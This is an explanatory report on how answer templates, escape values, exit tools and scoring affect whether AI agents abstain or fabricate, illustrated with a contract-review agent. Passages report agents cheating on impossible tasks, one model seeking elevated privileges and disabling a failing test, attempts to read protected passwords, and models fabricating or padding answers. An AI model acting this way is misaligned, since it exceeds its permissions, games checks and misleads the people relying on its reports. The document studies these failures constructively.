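This pattern appeared in 1,200 decisions by Claude Haiku 5.5 with a 2.1-second deadline. With thinking on, late answers gained about 0.25 over rejection, and on-time answers gained about 0.05. Answers that used more than 400 thinking tokens gained 0.53, but none arrived in time. Thinking delivered less than half the benefit of answering directly, although judging by the separate averages, the two would be about equal. A repeat with 300 new decisions confirmed that the averages overestimated thinking's benefit, but did not confirm which mode did better.

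The fallback matters for the contract agent too. If the program sends late cases to a person, a missed deadline delays the verdict but doesn't produce an unsupported one. A command that forces the agent to pick one of the two verdicts would make it guess, and readers couldn't tell from the answer that it had run out of time.

### Exits offered as actions

The contract agent needs a permitted way to end the run without a verdict. *AgentAbstain* (2026) defines abstention for agents to include refusing, asking for clarification and withholding an important action. It notes that an agent may discover the reason to abstain only after using its tools, and may not be able to undo an action it has already taken.

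Developers can offer these choices as tools. A question tool pauses the work until someone answers, so it is useful only if someone is available. A flag tool ends the run and passes the task to a person. A tool that ends the conversation may leave the user without an explanation. An escape value in the answer's fields can also record that evidence is missing, but it doesn't by itself prompt anyone to supply it.

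In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues tested a way for agents to stop early on one set of impossible tasks, adapted from real software bugs. Agents normally received feedback after each failed submission and had to keep working. With the flag, they were told to submit the phrase `flag_for_human_intervention` if they found an error in the task, and submitting it ended the run immediately.

The flag reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the original, solvable tasks fell by a relatively small amount.

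The usual prompt for these tasks was already strict, adapted from one that told models to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. Permission in the prompt was therefore not enough for GPT-5 and o3 while the loop kept prompting them for another submission. But the flag came with its own instructions, so the experiment does not separate the effect of being able to leave from the effect of another reminder. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

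Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied a situation closer to the missing page by adding obstacles, such as unreadable files or a missing software package, to solvable coding tasks. For each obstacle, they defined the evidence that would show an agent it needed outside help, so they could distinguish giving up too soon from continuing pointlessly. When agents got enough of this evidence, they usually had it by about step 7 or 8 of the 80 they were allowed.

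In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix code in a folder it could not change. By the fifth step, it had found that only someone with higher privileges could restore access. It then tried to gain those privileges, disabled the failing test, and continued until its budget ran out.

Across eight models, adding an `escalate_to_human` tool with instructions reduced the share of runs that exhausted their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%, even though agents could already finish by reporting that their work was unverified. Unsafe requests made after the evidence was sufficient, such as attempts to read protected passwords, fell from 3.89% to 0.68% of runs.

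The benefit was large for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but close to zero for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used the tool. Some agents also escalated temporary faults that would have cleared if they had tried again. A stop hook could be harmful when an agent has lost access to a file or a page is missing, because forcing the agent to continue cannot restore the access or supply the page.

The escalation tool was also an answer template, with fields for the obstacle, the evidence, the attempted repairs and the help needed. In nearly all reports, the agent named the obstacle and the help it needed, but in 35.7% it only partly described its progress and what it had verified. A person taking over the contract case would need to know which pages the agent had read as well as which one was missing.

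### Exit tools and exit phrases

*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) compared three ways for a model to leave a conversation: calling a tool, writing a set phrase, and answering when the program interrupts to ask whether it wants to leave. The paper studied the preferences and possible welfare of AI systems, so its conversations included abuse and harmful requests rather than tasks with missing evidence.

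The researchers presented both the tool and the phrase `SWITCHCONVERSATION` as ways for the model to move to a new interaction. They avoided the words "end the conversation" because they thought this wording might discourage models from leaving. They also told the models that leaving would not affect the current conversation.

Each method has drawbacks. A tool works only with models that can call tools. A phrase works with any model but can be hard to remove from the text a user sees. Models also sometimes changed the phrase's capitalisation, so the program had to ignore case. In a long conversation, models may fail to use the tool or the phrase. Asking the model directly avoids that problem but needs extra model calls, and the order of the options can influence the answer.

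When three open models continued real conversations, they chose to leave 0.28% to 32% of the conversations, depending on the model, method and dataset. The upper figures are probably too high. A check of one model's answers when asked directly about leaving found that 22% of its apparent exits were mistakes. For example, after a user had asked it to rephrase text, the model rephrased the question about leaving. The conversations also contained replies from other models, which could raise the exit rate by up to four times. Adjusting for both problems gives an estimated range of 0.06% to 7%.

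The method also changed which conversations a model left, and the researchers could not explain why. A developer can't assume, then, that a tool and a phrase with similar wording will be used in the same cases. For the contract agent, a useful test would compare a flag tool with a flag phrase on complete and incomplete scans, counting the guesses each prevents and the answerable questions each sends to a person.

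## What happens when the template has no place for "I don't know"

An agent that must answer before its run can end can still abstain if one of the fields allows it. The contract schema has no such field, so with page 9 missing, either verdict would be a fabrication, meaning a concrete value that the input can't support.

### Questions with no answer in the input

Usman tested this with inputs that deliberately left out the answer. The first set contained 40 social media posts on subjects such as health claims and city policy. The model had to describe how people were reacting to each post, but it saw only the post and its counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, and none of the replies themselves. The second set contained 20 support tickets. The model had to describe the customer's mood and complaints, but the tickets gave only details such as priority and call length, and the message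 read "call audio not transcribed".

Each model answered in three formats:

- Free text of two to four sentences.
- JSON with escape values, where closed lists included `insufficient_evidence` and other fields could be `null`.
- JSON without escape values, which required a sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote.

A program scored the JSON responses, counting anything other than an escape value as fabrication. A language model judged the free text, and a second judge agreed with it in 93% of cases. The table shows how often each model fabricated on the posts, ordered from least to most fabrication in free text. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except the Opus figures for each JSON format, which come from 53.

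| Model | Free text | JSON with escape values | JSON without escape values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
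| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 shows the largest change. It fabricated once in 40 free-text trials and never when the template had escape values. When the template had no escape values, it fabricated every time, for example by reporting that opinion was "mixed" and listing three themes from replies it had not seen.

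### Whether the form causes the fabrication

Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. The evidence is strong for GPT-5.5, because only the format changed and the support tickets showed the same pattern (0%, 0% and 100%). It is weak for most of the other models. The nine open models already fabricated in 91% of free-text trials on average, so a schema could hardly raise the rate, although Gemma 4 E4B and Mistral 7B did get clearly worse. Sonnet fabricated slightly less often in JSON than in prose, and Haiku stopped fabricating when the escape values were removed, because it refused to fill in the form.

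The 100% figures also result partly from the test's design. Without escape values, no valid answer is honest, so a model must either fabricate an answer or break the format. The last column therefore measures how readily a model breaks the format. Developers need to know this, but it doesn't show that the model failed to detect the missing evidence.

When asked about the tickets, GPT-5.5 chose a mood from the closed list in all 20 trials, such as "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket from a customer who had been in touch three times before. In the quote field, which accepted any text, it never invented a quote and instead wrote that none was available. The same object could therefore contain a made-up mood and an accurate note that nobody had transcribed the call, and a program that reads only the mood would miss the note. GPT-5.5 also invented complaints outside the quote field in 3 of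 the 20 trials.

The fabrications also differ in how much evidence supports them. Some of the labels were guesses with a little support, since likes are weak evidence of approval and repeated contact is weak evidence of frustration, but an invented quotation has no support at all. When labels come from a closed list, though, the reader can't tell which ones are guesses.

If JSON syntax made models abstain less, it should do so even when the answer is an open text field. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, tested this on 16 models with pairs of questions about simulated physics videos. One question in each pair was answerable and the other wasn't, for example because a wall hid a collision. Asking for JSON with a reason and an open answer changed the abstention rate on unanswerable questions by 7 percentage points or less for 15 of the models, and more often raised it than lowered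 it. The exception was LLaVA-Video-7B, whose rate fell from 35% to 15%.

An instruction to respond "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient had a much larger effect. It raised abstention for every model, from 30% to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison is indirect, because answering video questions is a different task from describing reactions to a post, but it suggests that the closed fields matter much more than the braces and quotation marks.

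### Escape values that models don't use

Adding an escape value for "I don't know" to the template worked for GPT-5.5 and mostly worked for Opus, but Sonnet still fabricated answers in 90% of trials, and the open models did so in 60% to 100%.

Usman ran five of the open models with constrained decoding to find out whether they were only failing to follow a request. This prevented them from refusing in prose but always allowed the escape values. All five fabricated in every trial. Over 200 trials (the paper's text gives 203, but its table adds up to 200), they never used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quote, but used it 12 times for a field about how controversial the post was.

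Usman interprets this as models refusing to use the escape value when it would mean not giving an answer. A simpler explanation is that they never treated the question as unanswerable. The same five models had fabricated answers in 82% to 100% of their free-text trials, so the escape values were probably unlikely outputs even before masking.

Two of the five, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, behaved very differently in another study that also enforced JSON with a grammar. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small models 1,000 factual questions, each with five retrieved passages. The first JSON field held the model's decision, "answer" or "abstain". When none of the passages contained the answer and the prompt told the models to abstain if information was lacking, they answered at most 1% of the questions. Even without that instruction, Llama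 and Qwen answered fewer than 4%.

So small open models can use an escape value. The two studies used different layouts and tasks, which might explain the gap. Setiawan asked for one decision about the whole answer before any content, while Usman offered a separate escape value in each field. A missing fact may also be easier to notice than a missing reaction to a post with 12,400 likes. Nobody has yet tried both layouts on the same questions.

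### An instruction that the schema overrode

Many developers would try to prevent fabrication with a line in the prompt. Usman's instruction told the model not to infer sentiment and to say when there was no reaction data. This cut fabrication from 39% to 4% in free text on an earlier version of the task.

When the schema had required fields and no way to answer "I don't know", the instruction made no difference to four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it set every field to `null`, although the schema didn't offer that option. Opus mostly avoided fabricating with or without the instruction.

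This part of the study had only ten trials per model, and ten fabrications out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 70%, so the instruction could have helped somewhat without the test detecting it. The models also could not follow the instruction without breaking the schema. The result still matters to a developer who tests a prompt in free text and then switches to JSON, because the earlier test no longer shows whether the instruction works.

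### Models that broke the format

Haiku refused to fill in the required form in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it couldn't honestly complete it. Opus refused in 39 of 53. On the support tickets, Haiku and Sonnet both refused every time. Opus returned valid JSON of its own design, with a status of `insufficient_data` and a reason. A program could at least read this response if its developer had anticipated it.

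These refusals stopped when the tickets included a transcript, and GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every required field correctly in all 20 trials. Refusal also depended on the subject. Sonnet fabricated answers in 90% of trials about the crowd's reaction and in none about the customer, so a low fabrication rate on one form is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

A program that expects the schema will treat a prose refusal as an error. It may discard the explanation or ask the model to try again, which adds to the pressure to invent an answer. Usman didn't enforce the schema on the closed models. Strict enforcement, which many developers use, would have blocked prose replies, so Haiku's 0% doesn't show what it would return under that setting.

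The study has other limits. It is by a single author and covers two domains of synthetic English text. The closed models ran through their vendors' command-line tools, which may add hidden instructions. Usman also attributes the differences among the Claude models to training, but the experiment compared only their outputs and included no information about how Anthropic trained them.

### Lists with a minimum length

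A schema can also demand too much by setting a minimum number of list entries. Suppose the developer asks the contract agent to list the termination clauses and requires at least three. If the contract has only one, the agent has to add two entries that don't belong.

In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) tested eight open models on 558 real documents, such as emails, receipts and job advertisements, each with a known number of correct items. They registered their plan in advance. The schema asked for at least one, three or five items, and the software either showed the model this minimum without enforcing it or did both. The results below are for minimums of three and five on documents that had fewer correct items than the minimum.

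| Condition | Lists longer than the true count |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.5% |
| Minimum shown | 55.4% |
| Minimum shown, with a line saying fewer items are fine | 31.0% |
| Minimum enforced | 90.1% |
| Minimum enforced, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0% |

The first row shows that models often list too many items even without a minimum. But showing a minimum didn't lengthen lists when the document already contained enough items, so the extra entries with a minimum came from slots that the document couldn't fill.

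The models filled most of these slots with real text. One email contained a single request, and Qwen3.5-9B returned it along with a sentence of background and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". A check that each entry occurs in the source would have missed this, and it would have passed 47% of all the extra entries given when a minimum was shown. In the contract case, an agent could pad its list with real clauses about payment or delivery.

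"N/A" helped much more here than the escape values did in Usman's tests of open models, though the two smallest models still padded 83% and 90% of their lists. Telling models that fewer items are fine removed the padding effect on average, but they then missed 24.3% of correct items, compared with 17.0% when there was no minimum.

Automatic retries can turn honest short answers into padded ones. Some software responds to a list that is too short by sending the validation error back to the model. Among the short lists sent back to Qwen3.5-9B, the share that exceeded the true count rose from 10% to 69% after the retry. For Kimi K3, it rose from 14% to 78%.

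When there weren't enough items to fill a list, Qwen3.5-9B padded it more often with thinking on (81% to 83% of cases) than with thinking off (43% to 47%). A search for relevant phrases found mentions of the shortage in its thinking in almost nine out of ten of the padded cases, so the model often noted the shortage and then padded the list.

Few real schemas require a list to have three or more entries. In a collection of 9,542 real schemas, 7.7% required at least one entry in a list of text or objects, and only 0.3% required two or more. Requiring one entry still matters when the correct list is empty. On such documents, enforcing this minimum raised the share of responses with at least one substantive entry from 35% to 82%, and allowing "N/A" lowered it to 30%.

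Barali and Paudel tested no closed models. GPT-5.5 made things up three times in 20 tickets, which suggests that closed models may pad less, but this is too little evidence to rely on.

### Too much abstention and too little

An escape value can also cause the opposite error, where a model declines to answer a question that has a definite answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small commercial models on 1,000 logic problems in which a conclusion was either true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 20 points on average, and the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems.

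The researchers then took the problems on which the models had abstained and removed the option. The models got about 66% of them right, where guessing would give 50%. This is less dramatic than it may sound. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = 0.66$$

so $k$ is 0.32. On this simple model, about a third of the abstentions were on problems that the models could solve, and the rest were on problems where they would have been guessing. Whether a 66% chance of being right justifies an answer depends on the cost of a mistake.

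When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" or "Triangular", the models chose it almost as often. One model's response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The models chose "Unknown" much more often when the premises didn't settle the question than when they did. The models also abstained more on harder problems, and among instruction-trained versions of Gemma 4, larger models abstained less.

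Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option multiple-choice questions had little effect. The models chose it for 0.2% to 7.4% of questions, depending on the model and test. The contract question is closer to the true-or-false problems because it has two opposite verdicts and a third value for doubt, so excess abstention is a serious concern for its developer.

On multiple-choice questions, models may instead abstain too rarely. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions. They told the models to output ABSTAIN if no option was valid, and that a wrong choice would lose a point while abstaining would carry no penalty. The models still chose a wrong option in 9.9% to 52.2% of cases.

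Lack of knowledge doesn't explain all of this. The models also chose invalid options on questions they had each answered correctly in every run when the right option was present. With that option missing, GPT-5 chose an invalid one 10.2% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 19.4% and GPT-4.1-nano 45.5%.

Raising the penalty from half a point to two points made little difference, but the wording of the instruction did. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose an invalid option on 31.2% of these questions when the prompt gave only the scoring rule, and on 9.1% when it also said that there might be no valid option. A schema should therefore come with a sentence explaining when to use its escape value, although some models will still pick the nearest available answer.

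### Revising the contract schema

The smallest change to the contract schema is to let the clause be empty:

```json
"clause": {"type": ["string", "null"]}
```

If the clause field can be `null`, the agent no longer has to cite a clause it hasn't seen. But it must still choose "permitted" or "not permitted", so it has to make up the main answer. The `null` is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the page is missing, that the contract has no termination clause, or that the agent didn't look for one.

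The second change adds a third verdict:

```json
"verdict": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["permitted", "not permitted", "insufficient evidence"]
}
```

Now the agent can abstain, and a program can sort the incomplete contracts from the rest. The value also starts differently from the other two, which avoids the masking problem with "not stated" and "not permitted". However, a reader still can't tell what evidence was missing. The `confidence` number also becomes hard to interpret, since 0.9 could mean that the agent is sure the evidence is insufficient or that it strongly suspects what the verdict is.

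The third version separates the state of the evidence from the verdict and requires a reason:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reason": {"type": "string"},
    "status": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["answered", "insufficient evidence"]
    },
    "verdict": {
      "type": ["string", "null"],
      "enum": ["permitted", "not permitted", null]
    },
    "clause": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
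    "confidence": {"type": ["number", "null"]}
  },
  "required": ["reason", "status", "verdict", "clause", "confidence"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The reason comes first so that it can affect the status. For the incomplete scan, the agent could return:

```json
{
  "reason": "Page 9, which should contain the termination clause, is missing. Clause 4 mentions notice under clause 9. Please send page 9.",
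  "status": "insufficient evidence",
  "verdict": null,
  "clause": null,
  "confidence": null
}
```

This keeps nearly everything useful in the free-text answer, including the request for the page. It also allows some contradictions, such as a status of "insufficient evidence" with a verdict of "permitted". The developer's program can reject those, or the schema can have a separate branch for each of the two statuses, containing only the fields that apply to that status.

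Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, provide the best evidence for reporting status separately from the answer. They forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool that always returned an unusable result. Across 688 tasks, 14.1% of its free-text replies were dishonest, meaning the model either stated a value the result didn't support or gave a false reason for withholding it. The rate fell to 0.9% when they required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` on a line before its answer.

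An instruction to check the result, without a named failure status, lowered the rate only to 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that naming the failure status made the difference. But the instruction that named the status also listed examples of unusable results, such as empty results, redacted values and unreadable text, and these examples may have contributed.

The form of the tool's response mattered even more. Under the original prompt, the model was never dishonest when the tool reported an error, but it was dishonest 45% of the time when the tool reported success and returned a redacted value. A scan that skips from page 8 to page 10 without a warning resembles the second case. The contract developer could have the page reader check the page numbers and report that page 9 is missing, so the agent doesn't have to notice the gap.

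Requiring a quotation would make an "answered" status easier to check. *BatteryLake* (2026), a system for collecting data on battery ageing, requires a verbatim source passage that supports each value it extracts. If no source states the value, the system returns an abstention symbol.

A status field won't help when the evidence is present but wrong. Setiawan altered a passage so that it supported a false answer and placed it among four irrelevant passages. Although the models were told to abstain when information was lacking, they answered 41.6% of these questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the false information. If page 9 came from an old draft of the contract, the agent could accurately quote the wrong clause and return "answered".

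### Testing with answerable questions

Every result in the tool-failure study was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have had a perfect score. A contract agent that always abstained would also score perfectly if it were tested only on incomplete scans. To detect whether an agent abstains too often, a developer also needs controls, which are matching cases the agent should be able to answer.

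Setiawan included such controls and found a drawback. When the passages contained the answer, the instruction to abstain lowered the share of questions the models answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. Of the 378 answers that became abstentions, 54% had been wrong, so losing them was arguably an improvement, but the other 46% had been correct.

Pramono and colleagues combine both kinds of error in one score:

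$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} \times \max(0,\; a_u - a_a)$$

Here $a_u$ is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, $a_a$ is the share of answerable ones on which it abstains, and accuracy covers only the answerable questions. A model scores zero if it always abstains or never abstains. When the prompt told Gemma 4 E4B to answer "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, $a_u$ rose from 43% to 76%. But $a_a$ also rose, from 3% to 26%, so the difference between them grew by only about 10 points.

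A developer who scores only the filled fields would give the agent no credit for correctly leaving one empty. Two separate 2026 benchmarks, both named *ExtractBench*, account for empty fields. The February benchmark distinguishes inventing a value for an empty field from failing to extract a value that is there, because the first adds false information and the second loses true information. The July benchmark gives credit for a correct `null` and penalises an invented value in both precision (the share of extracted values that are right) and recall (the share of expected values that the model found).

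For the contract agent, the developer could take complete scans with known verdicts and make two copies of each, one without the page that determines the verdict and one without an irrelevant page. The agent should abstain only on the first copy. The second would show whether it abstains at any gap in the page numbers or only when the missing page is needed for the verdict.

When most documents are complete, even a modest rate of excess abstention creates a lot of unnecessary human review. Suppose that 150 of the company's 3,000 contracts lack the decisive page, and that the agent abstains on 90% of the incomplete contracts and 20% of the complete ones. It would send a person 135 incomplete contracts, along with 570 complete ones that it could have handled itself.

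## How scoring and training shape answers and stated confidence

Whether an agent uses an escape value depends partly on what its training rewarded. Many developers train models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model answers each question several times, a program scores the answers, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The program must find an answer to score it, so this training usually relies on an answer template.

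### Rewards that need a readable answer

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, checked its model's answers. For mathematics problems with one definite result, DeepSeek required the final answer in a set format, such as a box, so that simple rules could check it. For programming problems, it ran the code against test cases. When a correct answer could be worded in many ways, a second neural network had to judge the response. DeepSeek used rules wherever it could because a model can't easily manipulate them.

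*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training with two rule-based rewards of equal weight:

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The accuracy reward depends on whether the final answer is right, and for mathematics the model must put that answer in the required place. The format reward depends on whether the model encloses its reasoning in a pair of tags.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) describes a similar scheme in which a right answer earns 1.0 and good formatting adds 0.1, so a wrong answer in the right format still earns 0.1. If the program can't parse a right answer, the model loses the whole 1.0. The accuracy reward therefore also trains the model to follow the format, and does so more strongly than the format reward.

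This trains a model extensively on fixed forms, which may be one reason newer closed models lose little accuracy with simple schemas.

### Gains that came from the template

When a model's score rises after such training, it may be reasoning better, or it may only have learned the template. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed how large the second effect can be. They gave two base models, which had learned only to continue text, the same mathematics problems with different instructions around the question. These included DeepSeek's instructions to put the reasoning and the answer in tags, and Qwen's to reason step by step and box the answer. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks before any reinforcement learning.

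| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 33.1% | 38.2% |
| Qwen's template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1's template | 7.9% | 0.0% |

They then trained the smaller model with three of these prompts, leaving out the worked examples. With a suitable set of training questions, it reached about 40% with each prompt. That is about 32 points above its untrained score with the DeepSeek template, but only about 7 above its untrained score with the bare question. Most of the 32-point gain therefore restored an ability that the template had suppressed.

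Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers trained these models on questions followed directly by answers, which would explain why extra wording hurt their performance. The Llama and DeepSeek base models, by contrast, were more likely to answer the question when they had a template. The result is therefore a reason to be careful about baselines, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning teaches only format.

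### Gains that came from the parser

A baseline score can also be too low because the scoring program fails to recognize the base model's answers. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that a base model's answers often didn't match the format the program expected, while a model trained on that program's data generally used that format. The researchers had to clarify the instructions and accept more formats.

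Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much answer format affects scores. On one science question, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model put B in a box. Both were right, but a program that reads only boxed answers gives credit only to the trained model.

Lyu collected outputs from pairs of base and trained models and scored them twice. One score came from extraction programs copied from public code, and the other from a more tolerant program that accepts an answer in a box or in the text. The gain due to format is

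$$D = g_{\text{reported}} - g_{\text{tolerant}}$$

where each $g$ is the trained model's accuracy minus the base model's. For four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics, the copied programs reported an average gain of 22.5 points on three general multiple-choice benchmarks. The tolerant program found a gain of 4.0 points in the same outputs, so about 82% of the reported gain was format. The share was still 79% when the prompt asked for a box, and 77% when language models read the responses instead of Lyu's program.

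These figures don't apply directly to developers' published gains. Lyu wrote the prompts and used some of the extraction programs on benchmarks they weren't designed for. The 82% covers only comparisons with a clear reported gain, and including the others lowered it to 75%. On ordinary mathematics problems, both kinds of model boxed nearly all their answers, so programs that read only boxes measured almost no format gain. A 32-billion-parameter pair trained in a different way also showed almost no format gain.

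Lyu reports that Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that rewarding a model merely for giving a boxed answer improved its score on a mathematics benchmark about half as much as rewarding correct answers. In an essay, Chandak and colleagues compared the base-model scores in seven papers with official scores and argued that part of the reported gains came from scoring the base models too low.

A developer choosing between two models for the contract task could be misled in the same way if only one of them puts its verdict in the place the parser reads. The developer can check for this with little effort by saving the raw outputs and scoring them again with a second parser.

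### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Suppose the parser works perfectly, and a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring still encourages invented answers. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none. To maximize its expected score, it should therefore answer whenever $p$ is above zero.

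"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors. The prompt told it to respond only if it knew, with the date in the form DD-MM. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper also examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

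In the contract case, suppose the developer trains the model with GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several responses to the same question. Each response gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

The scan lacks page 9, but the answer key is based on the complete contract and lists "permitted" as correct. Of eight responses, three return "permitted", three return "not permitted" and two return "insufficient evidence". The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. The three lucky guesses get an advantage of +1.29. The wrong guesses and the abstentions all get −0.77, so training discourages the honest answer as strongly as the wrong one. The model would learn not to use "insufficient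 evidence", even though the schema would still allow it.

The developer could avoid this by marking "insufficient evidence" as correct for incomplete scans, but that requires knowing which scans are incomplete. Kalai and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that scoring encourages guessing, but they don't measure how much of the guessing in current models comes from scoring.

### A threshold for answering

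Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, similar to the negative marking in some exams. The developer picks a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. The average score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p(1-t) - (1-p)t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The denominator is positive, so answering beats abstaining only when $p$ is greater than $t$.

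For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) The average scores for answering are:

| Chance of being right | Calculation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.50 × 3 | −1.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 − 0.30 × 3 | −0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 | +0.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 | +0.6 |

An agent that is guessing between two verdicts should therefore abstain. A company can also work out the threshold from the harm and good that verdicts do. If a wrong verdict does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, compared with sending the contract to a person, the penalty is 9 and the threshold is 0.9. Partial credit for abstaining also sets a threshold. If an abstention earns $r$ points and a wrong answer earns none, answering gives a higher expected score only when $p$ is greater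 than $r$.

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the confidence threshold in the instructions, so that the same model can answer a question when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. But Kim and Jung's multiple-choice tests suggest that stating a penalty may not be enough for a model that hasn't learned to act on it.

Several groups have built a penalty or credit into training instead. TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), the drawback is that each fixed penalty gives only one balance between accuracy and the share of questions answered. The paper's method trains a model to follow different thresholds, and it reports that this largely preserved the model's general abilities. *Rewarding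 Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave credit for abstaining and found that moderate credit could greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

### What a confidence field adds

A confidence field lets the developer decide later which verdicts need human review, whereas an abstention fixes that decision when the agent answers. If mistakes proved more harmful than expected, the company could raise the confidence threshold for accepting a verdict without running the agent again. It could also have people review the contracts with the lowest-confidence verdicts first.

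This works only if the number carries information, which researchers usually check by measuring two properties. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. If confidence is well calibrated, about 70% of answers given with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. Discrimination is how well the number separates right answers from wrong ones.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. It sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

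$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. Zero is the best score.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

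The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $c$ and the outcome $z$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Three hypothetical agents each read the same 100 contracts and get the same 70 right. Agent A always states a confidence of 0.7. Agent B states 0.9 for 50 contracts, of which it gets 45 right, and 0.5 for the other 50, of which it gets 25 right. Agent C uses the same two groups as B but states 1.0 for the first and 0.9 for the second.

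| Agent | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| B: 0.9 or 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| C: 1.0 or 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A threshold of 0.75 would send all 100 of its contracts to a person, and a threshold of 0.65 would send none. With Agent B and the 0.75 threshold, the company could accept 50 verdicts, 5 of them wrong, and review the rest. Agent C is badly overconfident, but a developer with some labelled contracts could fix that by reading 1.0 as 0.9 and 0.9 as 0.5. No such conversion would help the company choose which of Agent A's contracts to review.

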